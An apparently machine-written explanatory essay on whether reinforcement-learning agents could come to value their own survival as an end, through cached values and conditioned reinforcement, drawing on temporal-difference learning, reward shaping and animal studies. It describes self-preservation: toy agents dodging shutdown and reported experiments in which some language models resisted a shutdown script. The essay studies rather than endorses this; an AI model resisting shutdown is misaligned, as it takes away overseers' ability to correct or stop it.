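# Cached value, conditioned reinforcement and whether AI agents could come to value survival for its own sake

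## Valuing survival as a means and for its own sake

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number called a reward that scores the result, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings higher rewards. Many such programs also store estimates of how much reward tends to follow each situation, so a situation that merely comes before reward gains value too. Psychologists have observed a similar effect in animals. A rat that has heard a click before each delivery of food will later press a lever that produces only the click.

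An AI agent can earn reward only while it is running. If cached value spreads to whatever comes before reward, it could in principle spread to the state of running, and it might stay there after the original reasons for running have gone. Such an agent would avoid shutdown even if it had no work left to do. The better-known worry is that an AI would avoid shutdown to finish its work. The two are easy to confuse because the behaviour looks similar.

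### Two agents and one off switch

A mail robot begins its morning with three letters to deliver. Its control program is the *agent*, which makes the choices. At each step the agent faces a *state*, which here consists of two facts: how many letters remain, and whether a technician is about to switch the robot off. It picks an *action*, such as delivering a letter or rolling out of the technician's reach. It then receives a *reward*, a single number that training is designed to maximise over time. In this example, the reward is 1 for each letter delivered and 0 for anything else. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state ("if a letter remains, deliver it"). An *episode* is one complete run, from the start of the morning to the *end state*, after which the agent takes no actions and receives no reward.

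*Value* is the total future reward that the agent can expect from a state or an action. Designers usually count later rewards for less by using a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, the state in which a robot has three letters left and nobody in its way has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, or 2.71. If the bag is empty, the value is 0. The end state always has a value of 0 because no reward comes after it. An action can have a high value even if it earns no immediate reward. For example, rolling away from the technician earns nothing at the time, but it may lead to a state with plenty of reward ahead.

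Suppose the technician arrives, ready to switch the robot off at the end of the current step. The robot can deliver one more letter during that step, or it can roll out of reach, in which case the technician gives up for good. Delivering the letter earns 1 and then nothing. Rolling away with three letters in the bag earns 0 now and three discounted rewards later, worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or 2.44. An agent that picks the action with the highest value therefore rolls away. This agent, called the task agent here, places no value on running for its own sake and rolls away only because it still has letters to deliver.

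A survival agent in an identical robot gets a reward of 1 for every step on which it is still running and nothing for delivering letters. It gets 1 if it accepts the switch and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., which sums to 10, if it rolls away, so it also dodges. It may even deliver the mail if the office scraps robots that leave letters undelivered, because delivering them helps it keep running.

Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, defines the pair formally, under the names Type A (survival) and Type B (task). The survival agent's policy maximises

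$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}[\text{alive}_t]\right]$$

and the task agent's policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,r_t\right].$$

Here γ is the discount factor, $r_t$ is the reward at step *t*, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over everything that might happen. The bracketed "alive" term equals 1 while the agent runs and 0 afterwards. Altman argues that in most environments the two agents can behave so similarly that no outside observer could tell them apart. In the mail robot example, the task agent gains something from continuing to run as long as new letters keep coming, so it has the same reason to dodge as its twin. Their behavior starts to differ as the bag empties.

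| Letters left | Task agent: accept the switch | Task agent: roll away | Survival agent: accept the switch | Survival agent: roll away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2.44 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.71 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

With one letter left, the task agent delivers it and lets the technician throw the switch. With none left, it is indifferent, so any downside to rolling away, even using a little battery charge, is enough to make it let the technician switch it off. The survival agent rolls away in every row. The two agents would also act differently if the robot could deliver all three letters at once by burning out its motor. The task agent would choose a value of 3 now over 2.71 spread across three steps, while the survival agent would keep its motor.

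*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the general condition as an inequality in which an agent's objective favours continuing only when the value of continuing exceeds the value of stopping, with the downsides of each included. The inequality can fail because the task is complete, another system can take over, or the agent's criterion favours safety and authorised interruption. To tell whether a robot values survival as a means or for its own sake, we have to look at cases like these, which a busy robot seldom meets.

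### Means, ends and cached values

*Instrumental valuation* is valuing something only for what it leads to, and *intrinsic valuation* is valuing it for its own sake. Much of the AI literature uses "terminal" for "intrinsic", which can be confusing because reinforcement-learning textbooks also call the end of an episode the terminal state. Neither term implies feelings. Saying that an agent values running is a claim about how its choices depend on whether it will still be running.

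An instrumental value depends on a belief about consequences. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, a 2007 essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a person who pockets the car keys to drive to a supermarket for chocolate. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's chocolate, the person takes the keys back out. Yudkowsky then describes an ideal decision-maker that values only outcomes and scores each action afresh from the probabilities of its outcomes, so means have no separate worth. Any value assigned to them is a shortcut in planning, and a sensible planner must sometimes "toss away the cached value" and recalculate.

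A *cached value* is stored from past experience and used without working out the consequences again. Yudkowsky's ideal decision-maker never keeps valuing a means that no longer serves its end, but an agent that relies on cached values might, for example by still reaching for the keys after the chocolate is gone.

An agent can value something for its own sake and still give it up for something else. In Yudkowsky's example, a person can want their sister to live for no further reason, yet let her die if saving her would destroy the Earth. A survival agent that also has other ends might likewise accept being switched off when enough depended on it. Unlike the task agent, it would still value running even if running brought no further benefit.

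### Why survival serves most goals

The standard reason to expect AI systems to protect themselves is that survival is a means to their other goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent is still around to act. Agents with very different goals therefore share a reason to keep running, even if they don't value survival for its own sake. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to stay on because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

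This is less secure as a prediction about what agents will do than it sounds. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow distinguishes the claim that survival would be useful to an agent from the claim that pursuing it would be rational given the drawbacks, risks and alternatives. Being a billionaire would help most people with their plans, but most people sensibly do not try to become one. Gallow then imagines an agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and finds no better than even odds that it will make the choices that promote its survival. Gallow does find a bias towards choices that leave more choices open later, which can coincide with staying alive in a particular case but is not a bias towards survival itself.

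Gallow assumes only for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are chosen at random, and nobody trains agents that way. The result leaves open the possibility that an agent trained for a long time on long tasks would have good reason to avoid the technician, but that reason has to come from the particular goals the agent ends up with. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) adds that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for human preferences, so survival can help with one goal and still be the worse choice overall.

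None of this concerns valuing survival for its own sake. Bostrom notes that humans seem to place some final value on their own survival and that artificial agents need not. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that people could give an AI a self-preservation goal on purpose, either because they would be happy to see AI replace humanity or, more innocently, because they want something human-like to interact with. According to the argument from stored value, an agent could also come to value survival for its own sake without planning far ahead and without a designer intending it.

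Experiments on language models do not yet show whether resistance to shutdown comes from valuing survival as a means, valuing it for its own sake, or neither. Thorstad describes one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of them, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, managed to keep answering problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. A team at Google DeepMind later told three leading models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team explained the shutdown by telling the models that a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped out, although that is when a survival agent should have resisted most.

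However, Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reports that in shutdown-script tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, resistance rose when models learned that nobody would ever run them again. An interest in finishing the maths problems does not obviously explain that increase. Chin also considers tests by Anthropic and Apollo Research, and concludes that none of the evidence demonstrates a survival drive like an animal's. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is more cautious, arguing that the scenarios are so pointed that the results cannot yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns of behaviour triggered by the scenario itself.

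### The argument in five premises

Altman's survival agent has survival as its objective from the start. The argument from stored value concerns an agent that begins as a task agent, rewarded only for letters, and becomes something like a survival agent through learning. This argument needs five premises.

1. **Learning gives stored value to whatever reliably precedes reward.** The mail robot has often stood at a recipient's door just before a delivery, so standing at the door acquires a high stored value, although the door itself never earned it anything.
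2. **Being still running reliably precedes reward.** The robot has never delivered a letter while switched off. Doors, corridors and recipients vary from one delivery to the next, but the robot was running before every one of them.
3. **The agent can pick out "still running" and learn about it separately.** Something in the agent has to register the difference between running and not running, so that value can attach to that feature apart from the doors and corridors that came with it.
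4. **The stored value outlasts the worth of the rewards.** Suppose the office gives up paper mail and deliveries no longer earn anything. The value that the robot has stored for running stays up all the same.
5. **A value that outlasts its reasons amounts to valuing survival for its own sake.** What remains is an end the agent has acquired, rather than an out-of-date estimate or a habit.

Someone could accept some of the premises and reject others. They could agree that learning leaves a persistent value attached to running but deny that this makes running an end, just as a person who flicks a light switch during a power cut does not value flicking switches for its own sake. They could also accept the whole account of how stored values form and persist but doubt that a program can single out its own running as something to learn about.

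If all five held, an agent could come to value its own survival even if nobody had rewarded survival and the agent had never reasoned that survival was useful. The effect would not depend on the content of the task, since an agent has to be running to receive any reward. The usual ways of making shutdown acceptable to a task agent, such as letting the robot empty its bag or bringing in a second robot to take over the round, would no longer be enough, because the choice to roll away would have stopped depending on letters. Altman also sees a question of welfare here, since valuing continued operation as an end may bear on whether a system has interests that deserve moral consideration.

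An agent that comes to treat a means as an end can also fail at the original goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. The agent spends most of its time waiting in a common state, where the reward is 0. From there it can pass through a way station, where the reward is -1, to a goal with a large reward, and then it returns to waiting. The best policy is to go through the way station to the goal whenever possible. But suppose the reward function wrongly credits the way station with a twentieth of the goal's reward. If the goal's reward is 100 and the wait averages a thousand steps, the full circuit earns about 0.1 per step, while staying at the way station appears to earn 5. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is -1 per step, the worst result possible in the example.

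Marklund and colleagues prove that in this setting even a slight mixing of value into reward has the same effect, provided the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough. The mistake in their example is in a reward function that people wrote or that a system inferred from human choices. The theorem is therefore not evidence that an agent would make the same mistake with values it had stored itself, though it does show how much could go wrong if one did.

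An agent would need more than the stored value to resist shutdown. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a system that prefers to continue also needs actions that can affect the interruption and a policy that uses them. The value attached to running would also have to be large compared with everything else the agent values, because even a minor task, such as delivering one letter, would outweigh a small one.

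## How a state that precedes reward acquires a cached value

The first of the five premises, that learning gives stored value to whatever reliably precedes reward, is the least speculative. *Temporal-difference learning*, a basic method of reinforcement learning, does this by design. In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) proved the first formal results about the method and introduced it with the example of a weather forecaster.

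Suppose a forecaster predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday, giving a 50 per cent chance on Monday and 75 per cent on Tuesday. On Tuesday, a temporal-difference learner raises its forecast for days like Monday, because Tuesday's forecast is based on more information. A learner that waited until Saturday to compare all the forecasts with the weather would have to keep the whole week in memory. Arthur Samuel's 1959 draughts program already used the temporal-difference method, adjusting its score for one board position by comparing it with its score for the next.

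### The learning rule

Suppose an agent leaves a state *s*, receives a reward *r* and arrives in a new state *s′*. Before the step, its estimate of the reward still to come was the stored value V(*s*). It now has better information, namely the reward it actually received plus the discounted value of the place where it ended up. The gap between the two is the *temporal-difference error*:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

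The agent then moves its stored value part of the way towards the better estimate:

$$V(s) := V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. At 0.5, each update closes half the gap.

The mail robot carries one letter on each run. It starts in the mailroom (A), goes along a corridor (B) and arrives at the recipient's door (C). Handing over the letter earns a reward of 10, the only reward available, and ends the run. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and the stored values of A, B and C all start at 0.

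On the first run, the steps from A to B and from B to C produce no error, since the robot gets no reward and arrives in states that it values at 0. The delivery produces an error of 10, so C rises to 5. On the second run, the robot steps from B to C, which now has a value of 5. The error at B is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, so B rises to 2.25. A stays at 0 until the third run, when the robot steps to B, which now has a value, and A rises to about 1.

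The values stop changing once every error is zero, which happens when C is 10, B is 9 and A is 8.1. For instance, the step out of the mailroom gives 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0. The mailroom now has a value of 8.1, although nobody has ever rewarded the robot for being there. Researchers call it *bootstrapping* when an agent uses one estimate to correct another.

### When the reward stops

Now the office stops using paper mail, so deliveries earn 0. The robot keeps making its runs and updates each state's value as it leaves that state, first A, then B, then C.

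| Unrewarded runs so far | A (mailroom) | B (corridor) | C (door) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 8.10 | 6.75 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 7.09 | 4.50 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 5.57 | 2.81 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 4.05 | 1.69 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The door loses half its value on the first run. The corridor keeps all of its value, because the door still had a value of 10 when the robot reached it from the corridor. The corridor's value falls on the second run and the mailroom's only on the third, so after two unrewarded runs the robot's stored value for the mailroom is still what it was when the post was running. In a chain of twenty states, the first would keep its full value through nineteen unrewarded runs.

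The length of this lag depends on the algorithm. Sutton describes a family of temporal-difference methods in which each error also adjusts earlier states, by amounts that shrink with distance. At one extreme, the first unrewarded delivery would halve all three values at once, and the mailroom's value would drop to 4.05. But even then, the robot has to make the trip and go unrewarded before its stored values change, so a memo announcing the end of paper mail would have no effect on them.

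This gives limited support to the fourth premise, that stored value outlasts the worth of the rewards. The value persists at first, but it declines as long as the agent keeps visiting the states and learning.

### Looking values up and working them out

The robot so far is *model-free*, meaning it chooses by stored values or action tendencies. A *model-based* agent instead stores which state follows which and what reward each step brings, and uses this to predict and evaluate the outcomes of its options when it chooses. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (Morris and Cushman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a drive to work. A model-based driver has learned that a left turn leads to Cedar Street and that Cedar Street is the quickest way, while a model-free driver has learned only that turning left here is good.

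A model-based mail robot that reads the memo changes one entry in its model, the reward for a delivery, from 10 to 0. When it next has to choose, it can work out without making a single trip that the door has a value of 0, that the corridor has 0.9 times that, and that the mailroom therefore has a value of 0 as well. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) explains that a local change in the world usually requires a local change in the model, whereas every cached value that depended on the old fact is now wrong and has to be relearned. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) gives the same reason for expecting model-free learners to keep working for rewards that have lost their value.

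*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005) gives the best-known explanation of why a brain or machine would keep cached values when planning is more flexible. Daw, Niv and Dayan argue that each method is more accurate in different circumstances. Planning makes good use of scarce experience, since one new fact immediately affects the estimates for every state. But it requires searching a branching tree of possible futures, which takes time and memory, and the shortcuts that make the search manageable introduce errors that build up with each step. Looking up a cached value takes almost no calculation, so it adds almost no error of this kind, but new information spreads slowly through cached values, as the table above shows.

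Daw and colleagues modeled a rat that has to press a lever and then go to a food tray. The simulated rat estimates the value of each action both by planning and from a cache, tracks how uncertain each estimate is, and uses the more certain one. Early in training, it relies on planning. After long training, it uses the cache for the lever press, which is further from the food and needs an extra step of search, but still uses planning for the final approach to the tray. In a version with two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience with each, so it continues to use planning for both steps.

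The late switch to caching in these simulations depends on the assumption that each step of search adds error. A machine that could search accurately with little computation would have less reason to switch, so the model is not a forecast of what AI systems will do. It does show that an agent can rely on stored values without being defective. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) likewise treats cached values as a sensible trade-off in many settings. Decisions take little computation, but the agent can fail when it knows of a change and has not yet experienced its effects.

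One method in between, which Carvalho and colleagues discuss at length, is the *successor representation*. It stores how often the agent can expect to visit each later state, with later visits discounted, and stores rewards separately. From the mailroom, the robot would store 0.81 for the door. Multiplying this by a reward of 10 gives 8.1 again, and if the robot learns that deliveries now earn 0, the calculated value immediately becomes 0. But if somebody blocks the corridor, the stored 0.81 is out of date and the robot has to relearn it. Evidence that an agent adapts quickly to changes in rewards therefore does not establish that it adapts quickly to changes in routes.

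Stubborn behaviour doesn't always come from a stored value. Some psychologists argue that what looks like model-free choice is a planner picking a ready-made sequence of actions, as when someone decides to tie their shoes and then does it without choosing each movement. The individual steps then have no value of their own, though the whole sequence may. Morris and Cushman tested the idea with a two-stage choice game, redesigned so that the two explanations predicted different choices, and found that people used both fixed sequences and model-free values. A robot that keeps walking to the door after the mail has stopped could therefore be following a routine, with no value attached to the door.

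### Cached value as a conditioned reinforcer

A *conditioned reinforcer* is a once neutral stimulus that strengthens behaviour because it was paired with a reinforcer, such as a click that a rat will press a lever to hear. Stored values can strengthen behaviour in a similar way in an *actor-critic* learner, which has two parts. The *critic* stores the value of each state and computes the temporal-difference error. The *actor* stores a preference for each action in each state. After every step, the same error trains both parts. If it is positive, the critic raises the value of the state the agent just left, and the actor raises its preference for the action the agent just took there. *Multiplicity of control in the basal ganglia* (Bornstein and Daw, 2011) connects this split to an old distinction in psychology between learning what a stimulus predicts and learning which actions lead to reward.

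The error includes both the reward and the value of the next state, and the actor receives only the total. A step that brings no reward can therefore strengthen an action just as well as a step that does. Suppose builders add a loading bay with one door to the mailroom and another to an empty yard. The robot has never been in the bay, so the bay's stored value is 0. On its first visit, the robot takes the mailroom door by chance. It gets no reward, but it arrives in a state with a stored value of 8.1, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 − 0, or 7.29. This raises the actor's preference for that door, so the mailroom reinforces the robot's action as the click reinforces the rat's.

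It would do so even if the office had abolished paper mail the night before. Suppose the robot starts every run in the bay, takes the mailroom door each time, and goes on to make a delivery that now earns nothing. The errors at the door on the first five runs are 7.29, 3.65, 1.82, 0 and −1.37. The first three are positive, so on those runs learning strengthens a choice that leads to no reward. The errors shrink because the bay's value is rising toward the mailroom's, and they turn negative once the effect of the missing reward has spread back to the mailroom and lowered its value.

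The robot eventually loses the preference it gains this way, provided it keeps taking the same door and the actor's preference changes in proportion to the error. The bay's value then starts and ends at 0, so the positive and negative errors cancel and the preference returns to its starting point. If mail is still arriving and the values have settled, walking into the mailroom produces no error and strengthens nothing. A high-value state reinforces an action only when reaching it is better than the agent expected.

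Planning ahead does not completely protect an agent from this effect. Searching to the end of every branch is often impractical, so designers commonly let a program search a few steps and then use stored values for the rest. Daw and colleagues suggest that conditioned reinforcement in animals may combine planning and stored values in a similar way. The animal works out that a new action leads to a familiar signal, then relies on the value already stored for that signal. A mail robot that planned one step ahead from the loading bay would rely on the same out-of-date stored value as the model-free robot, and would also choose the mailroom door.

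### Why an agent cannot collect value

The mailroom now resembles an end for the robot, because it attracts the robot, strengthens whatever leads to it, and does both for a while after the deliveries no longer serve a purpose. The main objection to calling it an end is that an agent can accumulate reward, but not stored value, by returning to the same place again and again.

To see why, treat each change in value as if it were a payment, so that a step from *s* to *s′* pays γV(*s′*) − V(*s*). This is the temporal-difference error without the reward. The discounted total along a path through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ is

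$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big]=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[\gamma^{t+1}V(s_{t+1})-\gamma^tV(s_t)\big]$$

$$=\gamma^nV(s_n)-V(s_0).$$

Every value in the middle of the path is added once and subtracted once, so only the values at the two ends remain. For a given number of steps, the total doesn't depend on the route between them.

If a back passage led from the recipient's door to the mailroom, the robot could walk round and round without delivering anything. With the original values, the steps from A to B and from B to C each score 0, and the step from C back to A scores 0.9 × 8.1 − 10, or −2.71, which is about −2.20 after discounting. Every lap therefore has a negative total. If the office had instead turned the stored values into rewards, the robot would get 9 for entering the corridor, 10 for reaching the door and 8.1 for returning to the mailroom. One lap would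 bring about 24.6 after discounting, and endless laps about 90.6. Walking straight to the door and handing over the letter would bring only 26.1, so the robot would circle forever. The agent that stayed at the way station in Marklund and colleagues' example made the same kind of mistake, because the credit for the way station was in its reward function.

This cancelling is the basis of a theorem about *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that designers can choose any function Φ of the states, called a *potential*, and add a bonus of γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to every step without changing which policies are best. The bonus lowers the long-run total for every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(*s*), so the best action remains the best. The paper also proved that, apart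 from rescaling the rewards, no other kind of change is guaranteed to keep a worse policy from looking best unless the designer knows more about the task.

Klassen (2016), in a set of slides on the theorem titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a program that two researchers in the 1990s trained to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, every step has a reward of −1, and every step in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back then give a total reward of 1, and the rider can repeat them indefinitely. If the bonus is a difference in potential, the step back subtracts 3 and the two steps no longer produce a gain. Where there is no discounting, the long-run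 totals fall by exactly Φ(*s*) only if the end state has a potential of 0. A correct value function meets this condition, because no reward follows the end state. With any other potential there, every total shifts by one further constant, and the best policies stay the same.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners that store a value for each action in each state. One receives the bonuses, while the other receives none but starts with stored values that are higher by Φ(*s*). Given the same experiences, the two make identical updates, and under nearly all the usual rules for picking actions they are equally likely to make any given choice next. Rewarding an agent for changes in value therefore has the same effect as giving it different initial estimates. Those estimates can greatly speed up or slow down learning, but they are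 still estimates of future reward, and experience corrects them.

The same arithmetic distinguishes a stored value for running from the objective of Altman's survival agent. That agent gets a reward of 1 on every step, so if it stores a value of 10 for running, the error on each step is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0, and the value doesn't change. If a task agent has somehow stored the same value but has no more letters to deliver, each further step of running gives an error of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, which lowers the value. Without discounting, this error would be 0, and the task agent's stored value could last until the run ended.

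This is a strong objection to treating cached value as an end, at least for an agent that keeps learning, but it is weaker if learning stops. If engineers had frozen the robot's stored values and preferences after the second unrewarded run, the mailroom would have kept its value of 8.1, and the robot would have kept preferring the door that leads there. The 8.1 would still be a mistaken estimate of future deliveries, but the robot could not correct it. The objection also assumes that learning uses value only as a difference between one state and the next, but some forms of training turn a stored value into a reward that the agent can collect.

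## Conditioned reinforcement in animals

In the loading-bay example, the mailroom's stored value strengthened the robot's choice of a door even though deliveries no longer earned anything. Psychologists have studied conditioned reinforcement in animals since the 1930s. Their experiments bear mainly on the last two premises, that stored value outlasts the rewards' worth and that this value amounts to a new end.

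### Working for a light

Experimenters can test for conditioned reinforcement by training a rat to press a lever that produces a click and food, then stopping the food and checking whether the click keeps the rat pressing for longer. However, the click may do so only because it makes the change harder for the rat to notice. *The amygdala* (Fernando, Murray and Milton, 2013) describes a stricter test, the *new-response procedure*, which uses an action that has never earned food. The experimenter first pairs a signal, such as a light, with food, regardless of what the rat does. The rat is then given two levers. One produces the light without food, and the other does nothing or produces a signal that was never paired with food. If the rat comes to prefer the first lever, the light has become a conditioned reinforcer.

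The effect is reliable, though its strength varies between animals. In *Sensitivity to food and cocaine cues are independent traits* (2021), more than 1,500 rats could poke their noses into two holes. One made a lever appear that had previously come before food, and the other did nothing. The rats used the first hole much more. "Sign-trackers", which approach the signal itself when it appears, poked it the most, while "goal-trackers", which go to where the food will arrive, poked it less. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* (2022) reports that both kinds nevertheless learn equally well that the lever predicts food, so wanting a signal seems to be partly separate from knowing what it predicts.

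In *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) tested whether rats press for a light only because they expect food to follow. They paired a light with sugar water, then made the sugar water unwanted by giving it to the rats together with lithium chloride, which made them ill. The rats still learned to press a lever that produced the light, which they should not have done if they had wanted the light only for the sugar water.

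The illness was paired with the sugar, not the light, so the rats had never seen the light lead to anything unpleasant. A value stored for the light would not have changed, just as the memo about paper mail did not change the robot's stored values. The result is good evidence that a signal can keep its value after the reward it predicts has lost its own, at least until the animal has a chance to learn otherwise.

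### A particular food or a general good feeling

A signal could reinforce behaviour by bringing a particular food to mind, or by producing a good feeling that isn't tied to any food. A cached value is more like the good feeling, because a number such as the robot's 8.1 for the mailroom includes no record that it came from letters.

Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007), in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, tried to separate the two kinds of representation. In one experiment, 11 rats learned that a signal came before flavoured sugar pellets. The researchers then made about half of the rats ill after they ate the pellets, until those rats refused them. They made the others ill on different days, so those rats still wanted the pellets. All the rats could then pull a chain or press a lever, one of which produced the food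 signal for one second and the other a control signal. The rats responded more for the food signal (p = 0.043), with no detectable difference between those that still wanted the pellets and those that didn't. With so few rats, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but the result was the same in 12 more rats that served as controls in a later experiment.

The other kind of signal was harder to make. Burke and colleagues used *blocking*, in which an animal learns little about a new signal if another signal already predicts everything that follows. For example, rats might first learn that one light comes before banana pellets and another before grape pellets, which they like equally. The researchers then add a new sound to each light and deliver banana pellets after both combinations. The sound added to the banana light gives the rat no new information. The sound added to the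 grape light comes before a pellet that is just as good as expected but has a different flavour, so the rat can connect that sound with banana without connecting it with a better reward than it expected.

The five rats in this experiment worked much more for the flavour-only sound than for the uninformative one (p = 0.006). They worked about as much for it as for a light that had come before pellets from the start. The thought of a particular food is therefore enough to make a signal reinforcing. Judging by the rats that no longer wanted their pellets, something more general is also enough.

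A 2008 companion study from the same laboratory linked one of these effects to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes. As Burke and colleagues summarise it, rats with damage there worked normally for an ordinary food signal but not for a flavour-only one. Undamaged rats did no work for the flavour-only signal once the food had been made unwanted. That signal behaved like a means to the food, since its attraction depended on an idea of the food, which the orbitofrontal cortex supports, and on the rat still wanting the food.

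An ordinary signal can evidently affect an animal's behaviour both because it predicts reward and because it has a stored value. Similarly, an AI agent might avoid shutdown partly because it predicts more reward if it keeps running and partly because running has a stored value. Removing the first reason would weaken the avoidance without ending it, so a test that checked only whether the avoidance weakened would not detect the second reason.

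### Signals that never came with food

In *second-order conditioning*, an animal first learns that a light comes before food. The experimenter then plays a tone before the light and leaves out the food. The animal begins to respond to the tone, even though food has never followed it.

The psychologist Robert Rescorla made the food unwanted after this training. According to *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025), the animals then stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone. The tone had gained its value from the light while the light was still attractive, and the animals had apparently not learned to connect the tone to the food. The robot's mailroom likewise gained its value from the corridor rather than from a delivery.

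These animals stopped responding to the light, whereas Parkinson's rats still worked for one, but the experiments measured different things. Rescorla recorded how animals reacted when a signal appeared, and a reaction that prepares for food has no purpose if the food is unwanted. Parkinson and colleagues recorded what rats would do to make a signal appear. As Rigoli points out, nobody has yet made the food unwanted and then tested whether animals will work for a second-order signal, so it isn't certain that the tone would also keep reinforcing behavior.

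The order of training affects whether animals will work for a cue. Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, played 22 rats one sound followed by another, 12 times, before either had been paired with food. They then paired the second sound with sugar pellets. When the first sound played, the rats looked for food in the tray, so they had evidently linked the first sound to the second and the second to food. But they would not work to hear the first sound. Another 15 rats had the same training in the opposite order, with the food pairing first. These rats worked for the first sound about as much as for the second.

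The temporal-difference rule predicts this pattern. When the second sound has no value, moving to it from the first produces an error of 0, and the first sound gains no value. If the second sound already has a value of 10, the error is 0.9 × 10, or 9, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the first sound's value rises to 4.5. Later training with food raises the second sound's value but does not change the first's. If the same holds for artificial agents, an agent would not acquire a stored value for running just by working out that running leads to reward. It would have to pass from running into situations it already valued, though agents in training do that constantly.

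### Tokens and generalised reinforcers

A light paired with one food is only a rough model for the mail robot's running. If the office also has the robot carry parcels and water plants, running will come before the rewards from those tasks as well as from delivering letters. Tokens, which animals earn and later exchange, are a better comparison because a token can be exchanged for more than one thing.

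*Generalized conditioned reinforcement with pigeons in a token economy* (DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1936 experiment in which John Wolfe gave three chimpanzees choices between yellow poker chips, which could be exchanged for water, and black chips, which could be exchanged for peanuts. After 16 hours without food or without water, the chimpanzees generally chose the chips for whichever they lacked. The chips attracted them mainly as a means to something they needed at the time.

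In 1953 the psychologist B. F. Skinner argued that a *generalised reinforcer*, which is backed by several different rewards, should be stronger and last longer than a token for just one, because the animal is more likely to want at least one of them. For example, if an animal has no use for a given reward on one day in ten, a token for that reward alone is worthless on those days. A token that buys any of ten such rewards would be worthless on only one day in ten billion, if the animal's needs vary independently. Money is the usual example of a generalised reinforcer, and a quotation in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 5* (2016) adds attention, approval and affection from other people.

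For a long time there was little evidence for the claim in animals, and early experiments found only weak, short-lived effects. *Token Reinforcement*, an article from the Association for Behavior Analysis International (ABAI), notes that token systems are used universally in the services ABAI members provide, but the processes behind them remain largely unexplored.

DeFulio and colleagues reported the first lasting effect in animals other than humans. Their six pigeons could peck to light up green tokens for food, red tokens for water, or white tokens for either. When the pigeons were thirsty and every token took the same number of pecks, they produced more white tokens than red or green ones. They also switched to white tokens when the researchers required more pecks for the single-purpose tokens.

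But having more than one use did not make a token the most attractive. In *Pigeons' demand and preference for specific and generalized conditioned reinforcers*, Tan and Hackenberg (2015) gave six other pigeons choices between pairs of tokens. The birds preferred food tokens to white ones and white ones to water tokens. A white token could always buy food, so a pigeon that worked out what each token could buy should have rated it about as highly as a food token. However, exchanging a white token took an extra peck, and the pigeons had learned about white tokens last. Rigoli suggests that a signal's attractiveness may depend on how many situations it predicts reward in, rather than how many kinds of reward it predicts. This has not been tested systematically either.

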